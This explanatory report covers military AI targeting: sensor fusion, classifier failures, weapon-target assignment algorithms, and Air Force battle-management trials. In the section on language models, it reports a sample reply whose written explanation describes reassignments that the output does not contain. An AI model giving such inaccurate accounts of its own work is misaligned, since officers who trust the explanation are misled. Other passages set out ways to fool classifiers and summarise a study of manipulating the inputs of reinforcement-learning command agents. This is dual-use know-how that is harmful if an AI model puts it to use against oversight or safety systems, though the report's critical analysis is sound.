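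A larger change in the data can make a classifier unreliable. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a single missile using a sensor at a slanting angle. When it was given data from a different sensor, looking almost straight down for several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time but still reported 90% confidence. Fusion software that weighted reports by their stated confidence would give a wrong report like this more weight than a correct one with a lower confidence score.

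Bad weather had a similar effect on Maven. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Newer models may well do better, but the official accounts from 2025 and 2026 contain little information for checking this.

The Army, for example, has tried its aided target recognition software for drones with an operational unit and plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, reports that the Army trains the software on images from many environments so that it can find hidden and camouflaged targets, but gives no accuracy figures. The NRO, which runs American spy satellites, said in a 2026 speech that automation lets it deliver data from several intelligence disciplines "at machine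 speed", a claim about speed, not accuracy. The most relevant independent review, the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, is classified, including its only recommendation.

The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested and that errors can cascade until a system mistakes civilians for targets. Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. That finding covers the whole process of choosing and striking targets, so it cannot show how often a classifier was wrong.

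### Decoys and disguises

Unlike bad weather, an opponent can adapt to a classifier. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes how US Marines tested a system trained to detect people. Engineers spent six days improving it with Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them because it had been trained on people walking, though a human guard would probably have noticed a moving box.

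People are also easy to fool. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers. The copies looked real from a drone, and Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that they had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A second drone would not have helped much, because a good visual decoy fools both cameras. Combining the two drones' reports under the rule for independent reports would only have increased confidence in the wrong identification.

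A different kind of sensor would have had a better chance of recognizing the decoy, because a wooden launcher has no hot engine, sends no radio messages and may reflect radar differently from a steel one. An opponent can add a heater, a transmitter and metal reflectors, but each makes the decoy more expensive. The best argument for combining unlike sensors is that their errors are more likely to be independent.

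### Matching a signal to a ship

Sensors of different types are harder to combine because they measure different things. A radar gives range and bearing. A camera may show what an object is but not exactly how far away it is, and a passive radio receiver usually gives only a bearing. The software has to work out whether a satellite image taken twenty minutes ago and a radio signal received just now belong to the same ship.

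Software can locate a ship at the point where bearings from two receivers cross. An error of one degree shifts a bearing line by about 1.7 km at a distance of 100 km. If the lines cross at a right angle, the position is accurate to about 1.7 km in each direction. If they cross at only 10°, the error along the line of sight grows to about 14 km. Two receivers close together therefore give a poor position even if each is accurate. When several ships are transmitting, the software may also pair bearings from different ships and report one that does not exist.

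In April 2021 the destroyer USS *John Finn* used data of this kind to hit a target with an SM-6, without using active sensors to track it. According to Rear Admiral James Aiken, quoted in Scrofani and Miller's *All-Domain Sensor Network Orchestration from Seabed-to-Space* (2021), crewed and uncrewed vessels worked together, with some help from space, to pick up the target's own electromagnetic signal, develop lines of bearing and launch the missile. The search gave off no radar emissions for the target to detect. A ship that wasn't transmitting would have been much harder to find this way.

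The Naval Postgraduate School study that quotes Aiken modelled a much larger network, from sensors on the seabed to satellites in low orbit, for one demanding battle between surface ships. The battle required more than 200 network transactions over 24 hours. Scrofani and Miller judged this feasible if the satellites were available almost all the time, though drones or uncrewed boats might have to guide the final attack. They also warned that delays between sensing and fusion could make some combinations of sensors less useful. Their result comes from a model, and they recommended simulating a fusion system next, so it provides little evidence of how often software would match the right signal to the right ship.

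Machine learning can help with the matching. A neural network trained on past cases can learn which radar signals usually go with which types of ship, or which routes tankers normally follow, and use those patterns to score possible matches. Training requires examples with known correct answers, which are scarce for an opponent's wartime behaviour. A warship could also exploit the learned patterns by following a tanker's route with its radar off, so that the network scores it as a likely tanker.

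### Intelligence without an analyst

Until recently, a classifier's output usually went through an analyst before it reached a commander. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the Pentagon, has begun to remove that step for some products. In June 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said it was already circulating products labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth said these products were entirely machine-generated and the label was meant to let commanders, the defence secretary and the president judge the risk and ask questions.

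The label also shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or did both. Automatically sending out an analyst's findings is far less risky than automatically producing them. The agency would not release the template, so outsiders cannot tell how many products fall into each group. Whitworth added that for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a human may need to check the model's work.

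By September 2025 Whitworth was making a more ambitious forecast. He said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending combatant commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Hvylya's *From skeptic to true believer*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, says that when Whitworth retired in November, NGA had accredited two AI models for targeting and was producing machine-generated output.

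NGA was therefore issuing fully machine-generated products a year before the deadline, if Whitworth's description is accurate. It is not publicly known whether the step with language models happened on time. His successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, did not mention it in the May 2026 speech covered by Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), though she said humans would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports that on 16 June Rear Admiral Michael Baker, who oversees the agency's operations, described a more familiar division of work, in which computer vision helps choose the images and an analyst interprets them. Neither statement rules out the new products. The Pentagon had also ordered Maven moved from NGA to its Chief Digital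 and Artificial Intelligence Office in March, so NGA may no longer have been the office responsible.

Machine-generated reports make double counting more likely. Suppose a classifier finds a launcher in a satellite image, and a language model then writes a report that mentions the launcher. If fusion software takes in both the classifier's output and the report, it may count one observation twice because the two are in different formats. To prevent this, the report has to identify the image, since a label saying that a machine wrote it is not enough.

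### One symbol on the screen

The operator usually sees the result as a single symbol, with a shape or colour for the identity and a line for course and speed. American forces use a small set of identities, including unknown, suspect and hostile. An object with an 80% chance of being hostile may get the same symbol as one at 95%, and the symbol does not show how the software calculated either figure.

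The combined error can also hide disagreement between sensors, because its formula uses the sensors' expected errors, not the positions they report. If sensors with errors of 100 m and 50 m place an aircraft 600 m apart, the formula still gives a combined error of 45 m. A gap that large almost certainly means one sensor is faulty or the two are tracking different aircraft. A well-designed tracker would catch this at the gate, but an operator who sees only the fused symbol would not.

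The same is true of identity. Suppose the probability that an aircraft is hostile again starts at 20%. A single report that is four times as likely if the aircraft is hostile raises the probability to 50%. So do two conflicting reports, if one is 16 times as likely if the aircraft is hostile and the other is four times as likely if it is not. The crew should look for more evidence in the first case, but in the second they should find out why two good sources contradict each other, because one of them may be broken or deceived.

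Johnson and colleagues use the USS *Vincennes* case to show how difficult these decisions are. In July 1988 the cruiser's crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending toward them. The large displays in front of the captain did not show its altitude, so operators had to read it from a small screen and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

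Besides a track's symbol, a display can draw an ellipse around an uncertain position, list the sensors behind the track with the age of each report, and mark an identity that rests on a single source or on a machine's judgement alone. It can also keep a second possible identity visible. These features help people check the machine's answer before they accept it, but they take up space and attention. A crew watching several hundred tracks cannot open a list of sources for each one, so designers have to choose which disagreements trigger a warning.

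## How does software choose the best shooter for a target?

Weapon-target pairing means choosing which weapon on which platform should engage which target. The ships in the 1994 trial had no software for this, and they had little need for it because only two cruisers were facing one drone. But if 12 missiles approached a group of ships that could fire 20 interceptors, no crew could compare all the possible pairings.

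Mathematically, this choice is called the weapon-target assignment problem. According to *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), Alan Manne published the founding paper in 1958. He aimed to minimise the expected value of the targets that survive, and most later work has the same goal. Armed forces have had their own staff try software that pairs weapons with targets, but the evidence comparing methods comes from calculation and computer simulation, not live firing.

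### The formula and its limits

The software has to find the assignment that does the following:

minimise Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

- **V_j** is the value of target j, or how much it matters to destroy it.
- **p_ij** is the probability that one weapon of type i destroys target j.
- **x_ij** is the number of weapons of type i that go to target j. These are the unknowns.
- **Π_i** means multiplying over all types of weapon, and **Σ_j** means adding over all targets.

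The term 1 − p_ij is the chance that one weapon fails. If two weapons each have a 0.8 chance of destroying a target, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Multiplying this by the target's value gives the value that survives on average. The formula assumes weapons fail independently. If the same jamming would blind both weapons, the target's chance of surviving is closer to 0.2 than to 0.04.

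The software can't assign more weapons of each type than are in stock, and it must assign them in whole numbers. If a target is out of range or the weapon would arrive too late, the software sets p_ij to zero. If the rules of engagement forbid a pairing, such as a long-range missile against an unidentified aircraft, it fixes x_ij at zero.

*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) adds two conditions. The first weighs each weapon's cost against the value it is likely to save. The second sets a maximum chance of survival for particular targets, because a defender must be almost certain of stopping some of them, regardless of the average result.

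### Two weapons and two targets

Suppose weapon A destroys target 1 with probability 0.9 and target 2 with probability 0.8. Weapon B destroys target 1 with probability 0.8 but target 2 with probability only 0.2. One weapon of each type can be fired at the two targets in four ways. The table gives the expected value destroyed for each, which is highest when the expected surviving value is lowest.

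| Assignment | Both targets worth 10 | Target 2 worth only 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A at target 1, B at target 2 | 11.0 | 9.2 |
| A at target 2, B at target 1 | **16.0** | 8.8 |
| Both at target 1 | 9.8 | **9.8** |
| Both at target 2 | 8.4 | 0.8 |

When both targets are worth 10 points, pairing weapon A with target 1 destroys 9 points on average, more than any other single pairing. But that leaves weapon B with target 2, which it will probably miss, so the average total is 11. Assigning A to target 2 and B to target 1 raises the total to 16. The best shooter for a target therefore depends on how likely the other weapons are to hit each target.

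If target 2 is worth only 1, both weapons should go to target 1, because the second weapon raises the chance of destroying it from 90% to 98%, which is worth more than a shot at target 2. With target 1 still worth 10, the best assignment changes when target 2's value rises above 2.25. Somebody enters these values, so changing one can change the best assignment even if the weapons and the targets' movements stay the same.

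Norkin's extra conditions can also change the answer. If both targets are worth 10 but a commander requires at least a 95% chance of destroying target 1, both weapons must be fired at it, and the expected value destroyed falls from 16 to 9.8. If target 2 is worth only 1, firing weapon B adds 0.8 points. If B costs more than that on the same scale, the ship should keep it.

### Where the numbers come from

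The formula takes the values as given. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (Das, 2019) describes one way to produce them, in a simulated air-defence system that ran without human intervention. The program ranked each threat by its range, speed, altitude, angle of approach, type and apparent intent. For example, it rated a fast, low-flying, very lethal target nearby on a strike mission as a high threat, and a slow, distant reconnaissance aircraft at high altitude as a low one.

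Experts wrote these rules from intuition, and simulation tests were used to refine them. Because there were 1,215 possible combinations, the experts wrote only a small set of rules and let the program interpolate the rest. Users also entered a "conflict level" from 0 for peacetime to 1 for full-scale war, which changed how the program treated a target's apparent intent. Two command posts with the same radar picture could therefore rank the same aircraft differently if they entered different conflict levels.

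Errors in earlier steps carry over too. An airliner that the fused picture shows as a bomber enters the calculation with a bomber's value.

The kill probabilities are also estimates, and they vary with range, jamming and the target's manoeuvres. Suppose weapon B's real chance against target 1 is 0.2 instead of 0.8. The assignment that looked best, with an expected 16 points, would then destroy an expected 10 points, while the one that looked worse would still destroy 11. An exact calculation can't correct for this, because it uses the same wrong estimate.

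### Exact answers and quick ones

In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the weapon-target assignment problem is NP-complete. Every known method that solves all cases of such a problem needs computing time that grows explosively with the problem's size, and most mathematicians doubt that any method can avoid this. If each of 20 weapons can go to any of 12 targets, there are 12²⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹, possible assignments. A computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 120,000 years to check them all.

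Exact methods avoid most of that work. A common one, branch and bound, fixes part of the assignment and calculates the best result any completion could achieve. If that result is worse than one the program has already found, it discards every assignment that includes that part without checking each one.

Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2007), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, found optimal assignments for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets and, within a few seconds, almost optimal ones for up to 200 of each. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*, reported an exact method that solves large problems in seconds.

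Norkin's approach converts the problem into one that standard software can solve. Logarithms turn the multiplication of failure chances into addition. In the example, weapon A contributes 2.3 against target 1 and weapon B contributes 1.6, for a total of 3.9. Raising e to the power −3.9 gives 0.02, the same 2% chance of survival as 0.1 × 0.2. A series of short straight lines can approximate the remaining curve, and adding more lines makes the result more accurate.

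NP-completeness is therefore less of an obstacle than the 120,000 years suggest, at least for a battle involving dozens of weapons. It still matters because one case may take far longer than another of the same size, and a ship with 86 seconds before impact can't wait. The program can stop at a deadline and use its best assignment so far, and a branch-and-bound program can also calculate how far from the optimum that assignment might be.

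Some versions of the problem are easy. If each target gets exactly one weapon, the software doesn't have to multiply the failure chances of several weapons, and the Hungarian algorithm of 1955 quickly finds the best matching. The problem is hard when different kinds of weapon can be combined against the same target.

The simplest fast method is a greedy rule, which den Broeder, Ellison and Emerling published in 1959. At each step it makes the single assignment that adds the most to the expected value destroyed. If all the weapons are identical, this finds the best answer, because each extra shot at a target adds less than the one before. With different weapons it can miss the best answer, and in the example it gets 11 points out of a possible 16.

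A program can often improve a greedy assignment by trying exchanges of targets between weapons. Swapping the targets of weapons A and B raises the total from 11 to 16. Ahuja and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this search that can consider exchanges among many weapons together.

### Two shooters, one target

All these methods work best when one computer knows every ship's weapons. Without coordination, two ships may fire at the same target and leave another alone. Suppose there are two targets worth 10 points each, and each ship has one missile with a 0.8 chance of destroying either target. The ships destroy an expected 16 points if they fire at different targets, but only 9.6 if both fire at the nearer one.

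A single command post can prevent this by keeping track of what it has already assigned. Das's program, for example, checked availability before each allocation. But a command post that makes every assignment is an obvious target, as the nine-node kill web showed. Alternatively, all ships can run the same software on the same data, as CEC does for tracks. Each ship will then compute the same assignment, provided it also knows which missiles the others have left, but one late message could lead two ships to different answers.

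Auctions are a third solution. In the method that Mammadov and colleagues propose, the platforms share a list of targets and their values, but each knows the kill probabilities of only its own weapons. The platforms proceed in rounds:

1. Each platform calculates how much every possible change to one of its own weapons would improve the current assignment. These improvements are its bids.
2. The platforms send their bids to one another, and each sorts the full set from best to worst.
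3. Each platform accepts the best bid and deletes any others that use the same weapon or affect the same target. It then accepts the best bid that remains, and so on. Since all of them follow the same rules on the same bids, they reach the same result.

The deletions resolve clashes. The two ships, for example, each bid 8 points for the nearer target. Once one ship wins it, a second missile there would add only 1.6 points, so the other ship's bid is out of date. Bids that involve different targets do not affect one another, and Mammadov and colleagues prove that the improvements from such bids add up exactly. The platforms can therefore accept many bids in one round, which saves radio messages that an opponent might detect or jam.

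The team compared this method with two older ones in 100 randomly generated cases, with up to 15 platforms, ten weapons on each, and 30 targets. Its median result was better after one round, and in most cases the older methods needed three to six rounds to come close. One of the older methods was at a disadvantage because it allows only one weapon per target. In a second set of cases, with at most nine weapons and five targets, the new method came very close to the optimum within one or two rounds.

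An auction with a good median result can still do badly in individual cases. If weapons A and B belong to different platforms, the auction accepts A's bid of 9 for target 1, deletes B's bid of 8 for the same target, and sends B to target 2. The total is 11, the same as with the greedy rule. Further rounds do not help, because reaching 16 requires both weapons to switch targets at once, and each bid can move only one weapon.

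A more serious weakness is that every platform must wait for bids from all the others before accepting any. Mammadov and colleagues criticise a rival method for needing synchronised messages, but theirs has a similar requirement. They also assume that platforms do not know how many others are taking part, so it is unclear how a platform would know it had received every bid. If an opponent jams or sinks one ship, the others need a rule for when to proceed without it. The paper, which Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group supported, did not test this situation.

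### Shoot, look, shoot again

The basic formula covers one salvo. A defender with enough time can fire, check the result, and fire again only if the target has survived. If each missile has an 80% chance of stopping the target, two missiles will stop it 96% of the time, whether the defender fires them together or one after the other. But firing them one after the other uses an average of only 1.2 missiles, because the first is usually enough.

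Checking whether one interceptor has hit before firing the next takes time, however. Suppose a ship needs ten seconds to fire after detecting a sea-skimming missile at 26 km. Its interceptors fly at 900 m/s, and checking each result and firing again takes another five seconds. If the incoming missile flies at 300 m/s, successive interceptors would meet it at about 17, 12 and 8 km. If it flies at 900 m/s, the first would meet it at 8.5 km and the second at only 2 km. Against the faster missile, the ship would do better to fire two interceptors at once. A remote sensor that detects the missile earlier could also give the ship time for another check.

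In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues from the Naval Postgraduate School and the University of California, Berkeley, studied how to divide shots among several threats over many rounds. In their model, the defender has the same number of shots in each round and learns which threats survived when the round ends. They compared three aims: clearing all the threats as quickly as possible, maximising the chance of clearing them all by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible on threats already stopped.

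The best assignment of interceptors to targets can depend on the objective. Suppose two missiles are approaching and a ship has time for one salvo of two interceptors. Each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of stopping the first missile but only a 0.1 chance of stopping the second, which manoeuvres sharply.

| Assignment | Missiles stopped on average | Chance that neither hits | Chance that both hit |
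|---|---|---|---|
| Both interceptors at the first missile | 0.91 | 0% | 9% |
| One interceptor at each missile | 0.80 | 7% | 27% |

If the ship can survive one hit, the crew should send both interceptors at the first missile. If one hit would sink it, the ship has a chance only if the crew sends one interceptor at each missile. Software can calculate both results, but a person has to specify whether the ship can survive a hit.

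With more time, the order of shots matters too. Chen and colleagues prove that, for two threats, a later deadline shifts the best first round toward the harder threat, whether the goal is to clear both threats by the deadline or to avoid wasting shots. The defender can leave the easy threat until later, because a single shot will probably stop it.

They also found that spreading shots evenly among the surviving threats is optimal for all three aims if the threats are equally hard to stop, or if the defender has only two shots per round. When some threats are harder to stop than others, greedy rules that take difficulty into account came close to the optimum in their numerical experiments. Spreading shots evenly is still useful when nobody knows which threats are harder to stop, as may happen with a missile that a navy has never faced.

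These results depend on the defender always knowing which threats remain. A real radar may briefly mistake debris for a surviving missile, or lose a live one among the debris. In the model, the defender also gets new shots every round and must fire all of them, but a real ship has a fixed number of loaded launch cells and may need to save some for the next attack.

### Learning to assign

With reinforcement learning, most of the computing happens before the battle. A neural network assigns shooters to targets in many simulated engagements, and the training program adjusts it to favour choices that score higher. Once trained, the network produces an assignment in one quick calculation, without searching through alternatives.

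*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro, 2023) tests a neural network that assigns weapons to targets in an attack, not in air defence. In the simulation, a group of hypersonic weapons can detect moving targets only from about 30 km away, which leaves 8 to 16 seconds before impact. For each pair of weapon and target, the network receives three numbers: whether the weapon can reach the target, how long it would take, and how valuable the target appears. The score is the total value of the targets destroyed.

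The researchers compared the network with a general-purpose optimisation program and a simple rule that spreads weapons across targets while favouring valuable ones. They ran 30,000 simulated attacks with 10 to 20 weapons and 4 to 12 targets, then varied the conditions in five further scenarios.

| Method | Median value destroyed, main scenario | Share of the optimiser's result, all six scenarios | Average computing time |
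|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation program | 14.18 | 100% | 2,025 ms |
| Trained network | 13.05 | 89–94% | 1.5 ms |
| Simple rule | 8.78 | 56–82% | about 9 ms |

The network fell 6% to 11% short of the optimiser but was more than 1,000 times faster on average. Its speed was also more predictable. In the main scenario, the network's slowest calculation took 28 milliseconds, while the optimiser's took 72 seconds, which is several times longer than the attack would last.

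This comparison probably makes learning look more necessary than it is. The optimiser ran out of memory on problems larger than 20 weapons and 12 targets, but Ahuja and colleagues had solved much larger ones 16 years earlier with specialised methods. A specialised program might have matched the optimiser's quality in far less than two seconds. The optimiser's result was also an imperfect standard because it used average interception rates. The experiment shows that a trained network can be fast and fairly good, but not that conventional software would be too slow.

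In one of the additional scenarios, the defenders concentrated on the weapons heading for the most valuable targets. The network still achieved 93% of the optimiser's result, but each destroyed about a quarter less value than in the main scenario. Neither method accounted for an adaptive opponent, so their similar scores are little evidence of how either would perform against one.

The network should also be fast enough to change assignments in flight, for example when a defender shoots down a weapon heading for an important target. Gaudet and colleagues tried this with both the network and the optimiser and got slightly worse results than when they assigned weapons only once, at the start. They blamed their crude test of whether a weapon could still reach a new target. They also suggested that the last few seconds leave too little time to divert a weapon, in which case faster recalculation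 would help little.

### Asking a language model

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center used a large language model to assign interceptors to targets. They argue that conventional methods require someone to set fixed weights for distance, speed and priority, and that these weights may not suit a new situation. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini tables of distances, closing speeds, arrival times, threat levels and the priority of each defended site, and required it to return a list assigning each interceptor to a target.

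Ordinary software checked every reply. If the list was malformed, the software repeated the query, and after repeated errors or delays it switched to a conventional algorithm. Each query took one to two seconds, about as long as Gaudet's optimiser needed on average. That delay was acceptable in a simulated engagement lasting nearly five minutes.

The test was a single two-dimensional scenario in which ten interceptors defended three sites against ten incoming targets that did not manoeuvre. The interceptors stopped all ten. Autenrieb and Ostermann describe the results of the Hungarian algorithm, integer programming and an auction as "similar or comparable" to the language model's, but they give no figures for the difference, so it is unclear how far, if at all, the language model fell short of the best assignment.

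The design also makes it hard to tell how much the model contributed. The first assignment came from the Hungarian algorithm or a random start, and the model was instructed to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. If the run began with the Hungarian assignment, a program that repeated it might have done equally well. A newer model might choose better assignments, but this scenario would not show it because all the methods succeeded.

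Autenrieb and Ostermann see the model's written explanations as an advantage. But according to the explanation in their paper's sample reply, two interceptors were reassigned, while the assignment list is the same as before. The reply is only an illustration, but an officer who read the explanation without comparing the lists would wrongly believe the change had been made.

With the language model, people still have to make judgements about value by supplying the threat levels and the priority of each site. In the conventional formula, anyone can see how much weight these numbers carry and calculate when a change would alter the answer. The language model's weighting is hidden and may depend on how the instructions are worded.

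### Manipulated inputs

An opponent may try to corrupt the data that a learned system receives. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) studied this danger with a command agent, a network that directs whole units rather than pairing individual weapons with targets. The researchers, from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, trained agents to command tanks, infantry, mortars, scouts and aircraft in one offensive and one defensive scenario in a military version of the video game StarCraft II.

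The researchers then slightly changed the information reaching the agents, and in most cases the agents' scores dropped steeply. Some agents sent their forces to empty parts of the map or moved them back and forth around the same spot. In the attacking scenario, the aircraft that one agent needed to win finished with only 2% of their health.

The exception was a poorly trained agent, whose score hardly changed because it chose much the same actions whatever information it received. An agent that the researchers had deliberately trained only briefly behaved similarly. A system that resists manipulation is therefore not necessarily good, because it may simply be insensitive to its surroundings.

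The simulated attacker could alter the agent's data and knew the network's internal workings. These are large advantages that a real opponent would struggle to get. The results show a general weakness of learned agents, but they don't show how often an attack on real pairing software would succeed.

Exact optimisation is less fragile when the errors are small. Suppose the true value of target 2 in the earlier example is 2, but someone changes it to 2.5. The software then chooses a different assignment, but the score falls only from 9.8 points to 9.6, because the two assignments are almost equally good near the switching point. With a trained network, small errors may cause large losses unless its designers build in a guarantee against this. Large deceptions, such as a convincing decoy with a high value, can mislead any of the methods.

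Although finding the best assignment is hard, calculating the expected result of a given one is easy. Software can therefore compare a network's proposal with a greedy assignment in a fraction of a second and reject the proposal if it scores worse. This check would catch many bad choices, including some that result from manipulation. It would not catch false data if both calculations used the same corrupted track.

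## How have machine-made pairings performed in experiments and operations?

In the trials the US military has publicly described, pairing software worked much faster than people. The quality of its choices is harder to judge because the Air Force has released few figures on it and has not explained how it scored the choices. Officials have said how quickly the software works in war and how many targets American forces hit, but not how often its recommendations were wrong.

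In a machine-made pairing, software recommends a weapon for a target, someone with authority approves the attack, and a unit fires. Most published figures cover only the recommendation.

The Army's first Project Convergence exercise, in autumn 2020, was an early public demonstration of machine-made pairing. Aviation Week's *Networked Battlefield Vision Going Global In 2021* describes how satellites and drones sent images to a prototype ground station, where software identified targets without human help and selected a shooter. This took seconds, when it had previously taken minutes, hours or even days. The article does not report an error rate or who approved the attacks. The Army had also left out the other services, so choosing weapons was simpler than it would be in a joint operation.

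In an Air Force trial at about the same time, software that drew on about 60 data sources worked out how to engage drones standing in for cruise missiles, and an Army howitzer shot one down. The hit showed that the sensors, network and gun could work together. It is weaker evidence about pairing, because a gun can hit a target even if another weapon would have been a better choice.

### Two weeks to write the software

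The best-documented trials are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The 805th Combat Training Squadron held three in Las Vegas in 2025 as part of the service's work on JADC2. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, and each sprint dealt with one. Teams of programmers spent two weeks writing software for that decision while battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control post, tried the software in simulated battles with no live fire.

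DASH 1, in April 2025, dealt with the step before pairing: working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against a given object. Four companies and a military team took part, with American and Canadian battle managers, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that staff using the software made decisions seven times as fast and found three times as many valid solutions, and that the machines' errors were "on par with human error".

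The staff went through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. If half the crews had used the software first, the Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

### Two accounts of DASH 2

DASH 2, in July 2025, tested weapon-target pairing, which the Air Force calls "match effectors". Six companies, whose names the Air Force withheld, and a team of military programmers took part. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), by a reporter who watched part of the event, describes 45-minute simulations of an air attack. The available weapons included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber systems. When a task arrived, the software produced a ranked list of weapons, often with an explanation,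 and a battle manager chose from it.

The final test compared crews working alone with crews using the software, and measured speed, quantity and quality. But most of the published figures compare people with the software alone. They come from an official article, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), and from Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the trial. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports what he told reporters that September.

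| | Official article | General Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Crews without software | No time given | Three plans in about 16 minutes |
| Software | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Ten plans in about eight seconds |
| Number of options | 30 times as many as crews alone | Just over three times as many |
| Quality | Accuracy "on par with human performance" | Some plans not "completely viable" |
| What would improve it | One change to one algorithm | Longer development, with a person checking the plans |

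The two accounts of quality can both be true. Suppose people and software each produce valid plans 70% of the time. About one of three human plans would be invalid, as would about three of ten machine plans. The software would be no less accurate, but the commander would see more invalid plans. Neither account gives the crews' error rate, so "on par" could mean that both did well or that both did badly.

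The 70% figure is real, but it comes from only one team's software. According to the official article, a single change to the algorithm "would have raised" the software's share of valid recommendations to more than 90%. This is an estimate, and the article reports no second run to confirm it.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports General Claude's example of a faulty plan. The software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can block the sensor's view. In the pairing formula, this means using a clear-sky kill probability on a cloudy day. Such mistakes are hard to notice because the weapon would be a sensible choice in better weather. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager who took part, told DefenseScoop that the tools also produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message.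 He thought the Air Force needed to organise its data better.

Estimates of speed vary even more than estimates of quality. Cutting the time from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold speedup, but Breaking Defense divided each time by the number of plans and got a 400-fold speedup. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, said the machines were sixteen times faster, and one of the airmen recalled that the work took about ten minutes without software. These figures probably measure different parts of the task.

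Ohlund also said that two companies' programs had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A commander could not read about 300 solutions per problem, so the software's ranking matters more than the number of solutions. None of the published accounts reports how often the top-ranked option was a good one.

### Where 97% and 48% come from

In DASH 3, which began in September 2025, the best software's plans were viable 97% of the time, and people's plans only 48%. Both figures appear in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official article by Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that includes the host squadron. AFRL's *Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming* dates the article to 5 January 2026.

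The task was larger than in DASH 2. Seven teams wrote software to produce whole battle plans, and American, Canadian and British personnel tried it. A plan for a bomber might include its route, refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber support and the suppression of air defences on the route. Ohlund said the software could produce such plans in under a minute and was up to 90% faster than traditional methods. People typically took about 19 minutes. Cutting that by 90% would leave nearly two minutes, so the two speed claims must come from different measurements.

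Ohlund's full phrase was "97% viability and tactical validity". Henley does not define either term or say who judged the plans, by what criteria, or how many there were. In ordinary military usage, a viable plan is one the available forces could carry out, but it is not necessarily the best plan or one that would have succeeded. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who used the tools, described some of their outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Either the judges counted unfinished plans as viable, or she was describing weaker tools than the one that scored 97%.

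The comparison also favours the machines because it sets the best software against typical human performance. Henley gives no average for all seven teams. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap of 49 percentage points. Even if people had made only 25 plans, 12 of them viable, the margin of error would be about 20 points.

The people may have scored badly partly because they were working with unfamiliar weapons. During DASH 2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. If the same was true in DASH 3, a headquarters staff with naval, space and cyber specialists might have done much better than 48%. The software would still be useful to a crew without such specialists.

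The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. The 97% figure therefore does not show that the developers had solved General Claude's cloud problem. Ohlund said his team saw no "hallucinations", meaning false or irrelevant outputs, but added that language models unfamiliar with military jargon remained a risk.

### Three tools in a row

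In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a two-week trial called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One program recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons for doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. Six companies and the squadron's programmers took part again, and Space Force members joined the battle managers. In each simulation, programs from three different teams exchanged data through software from the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

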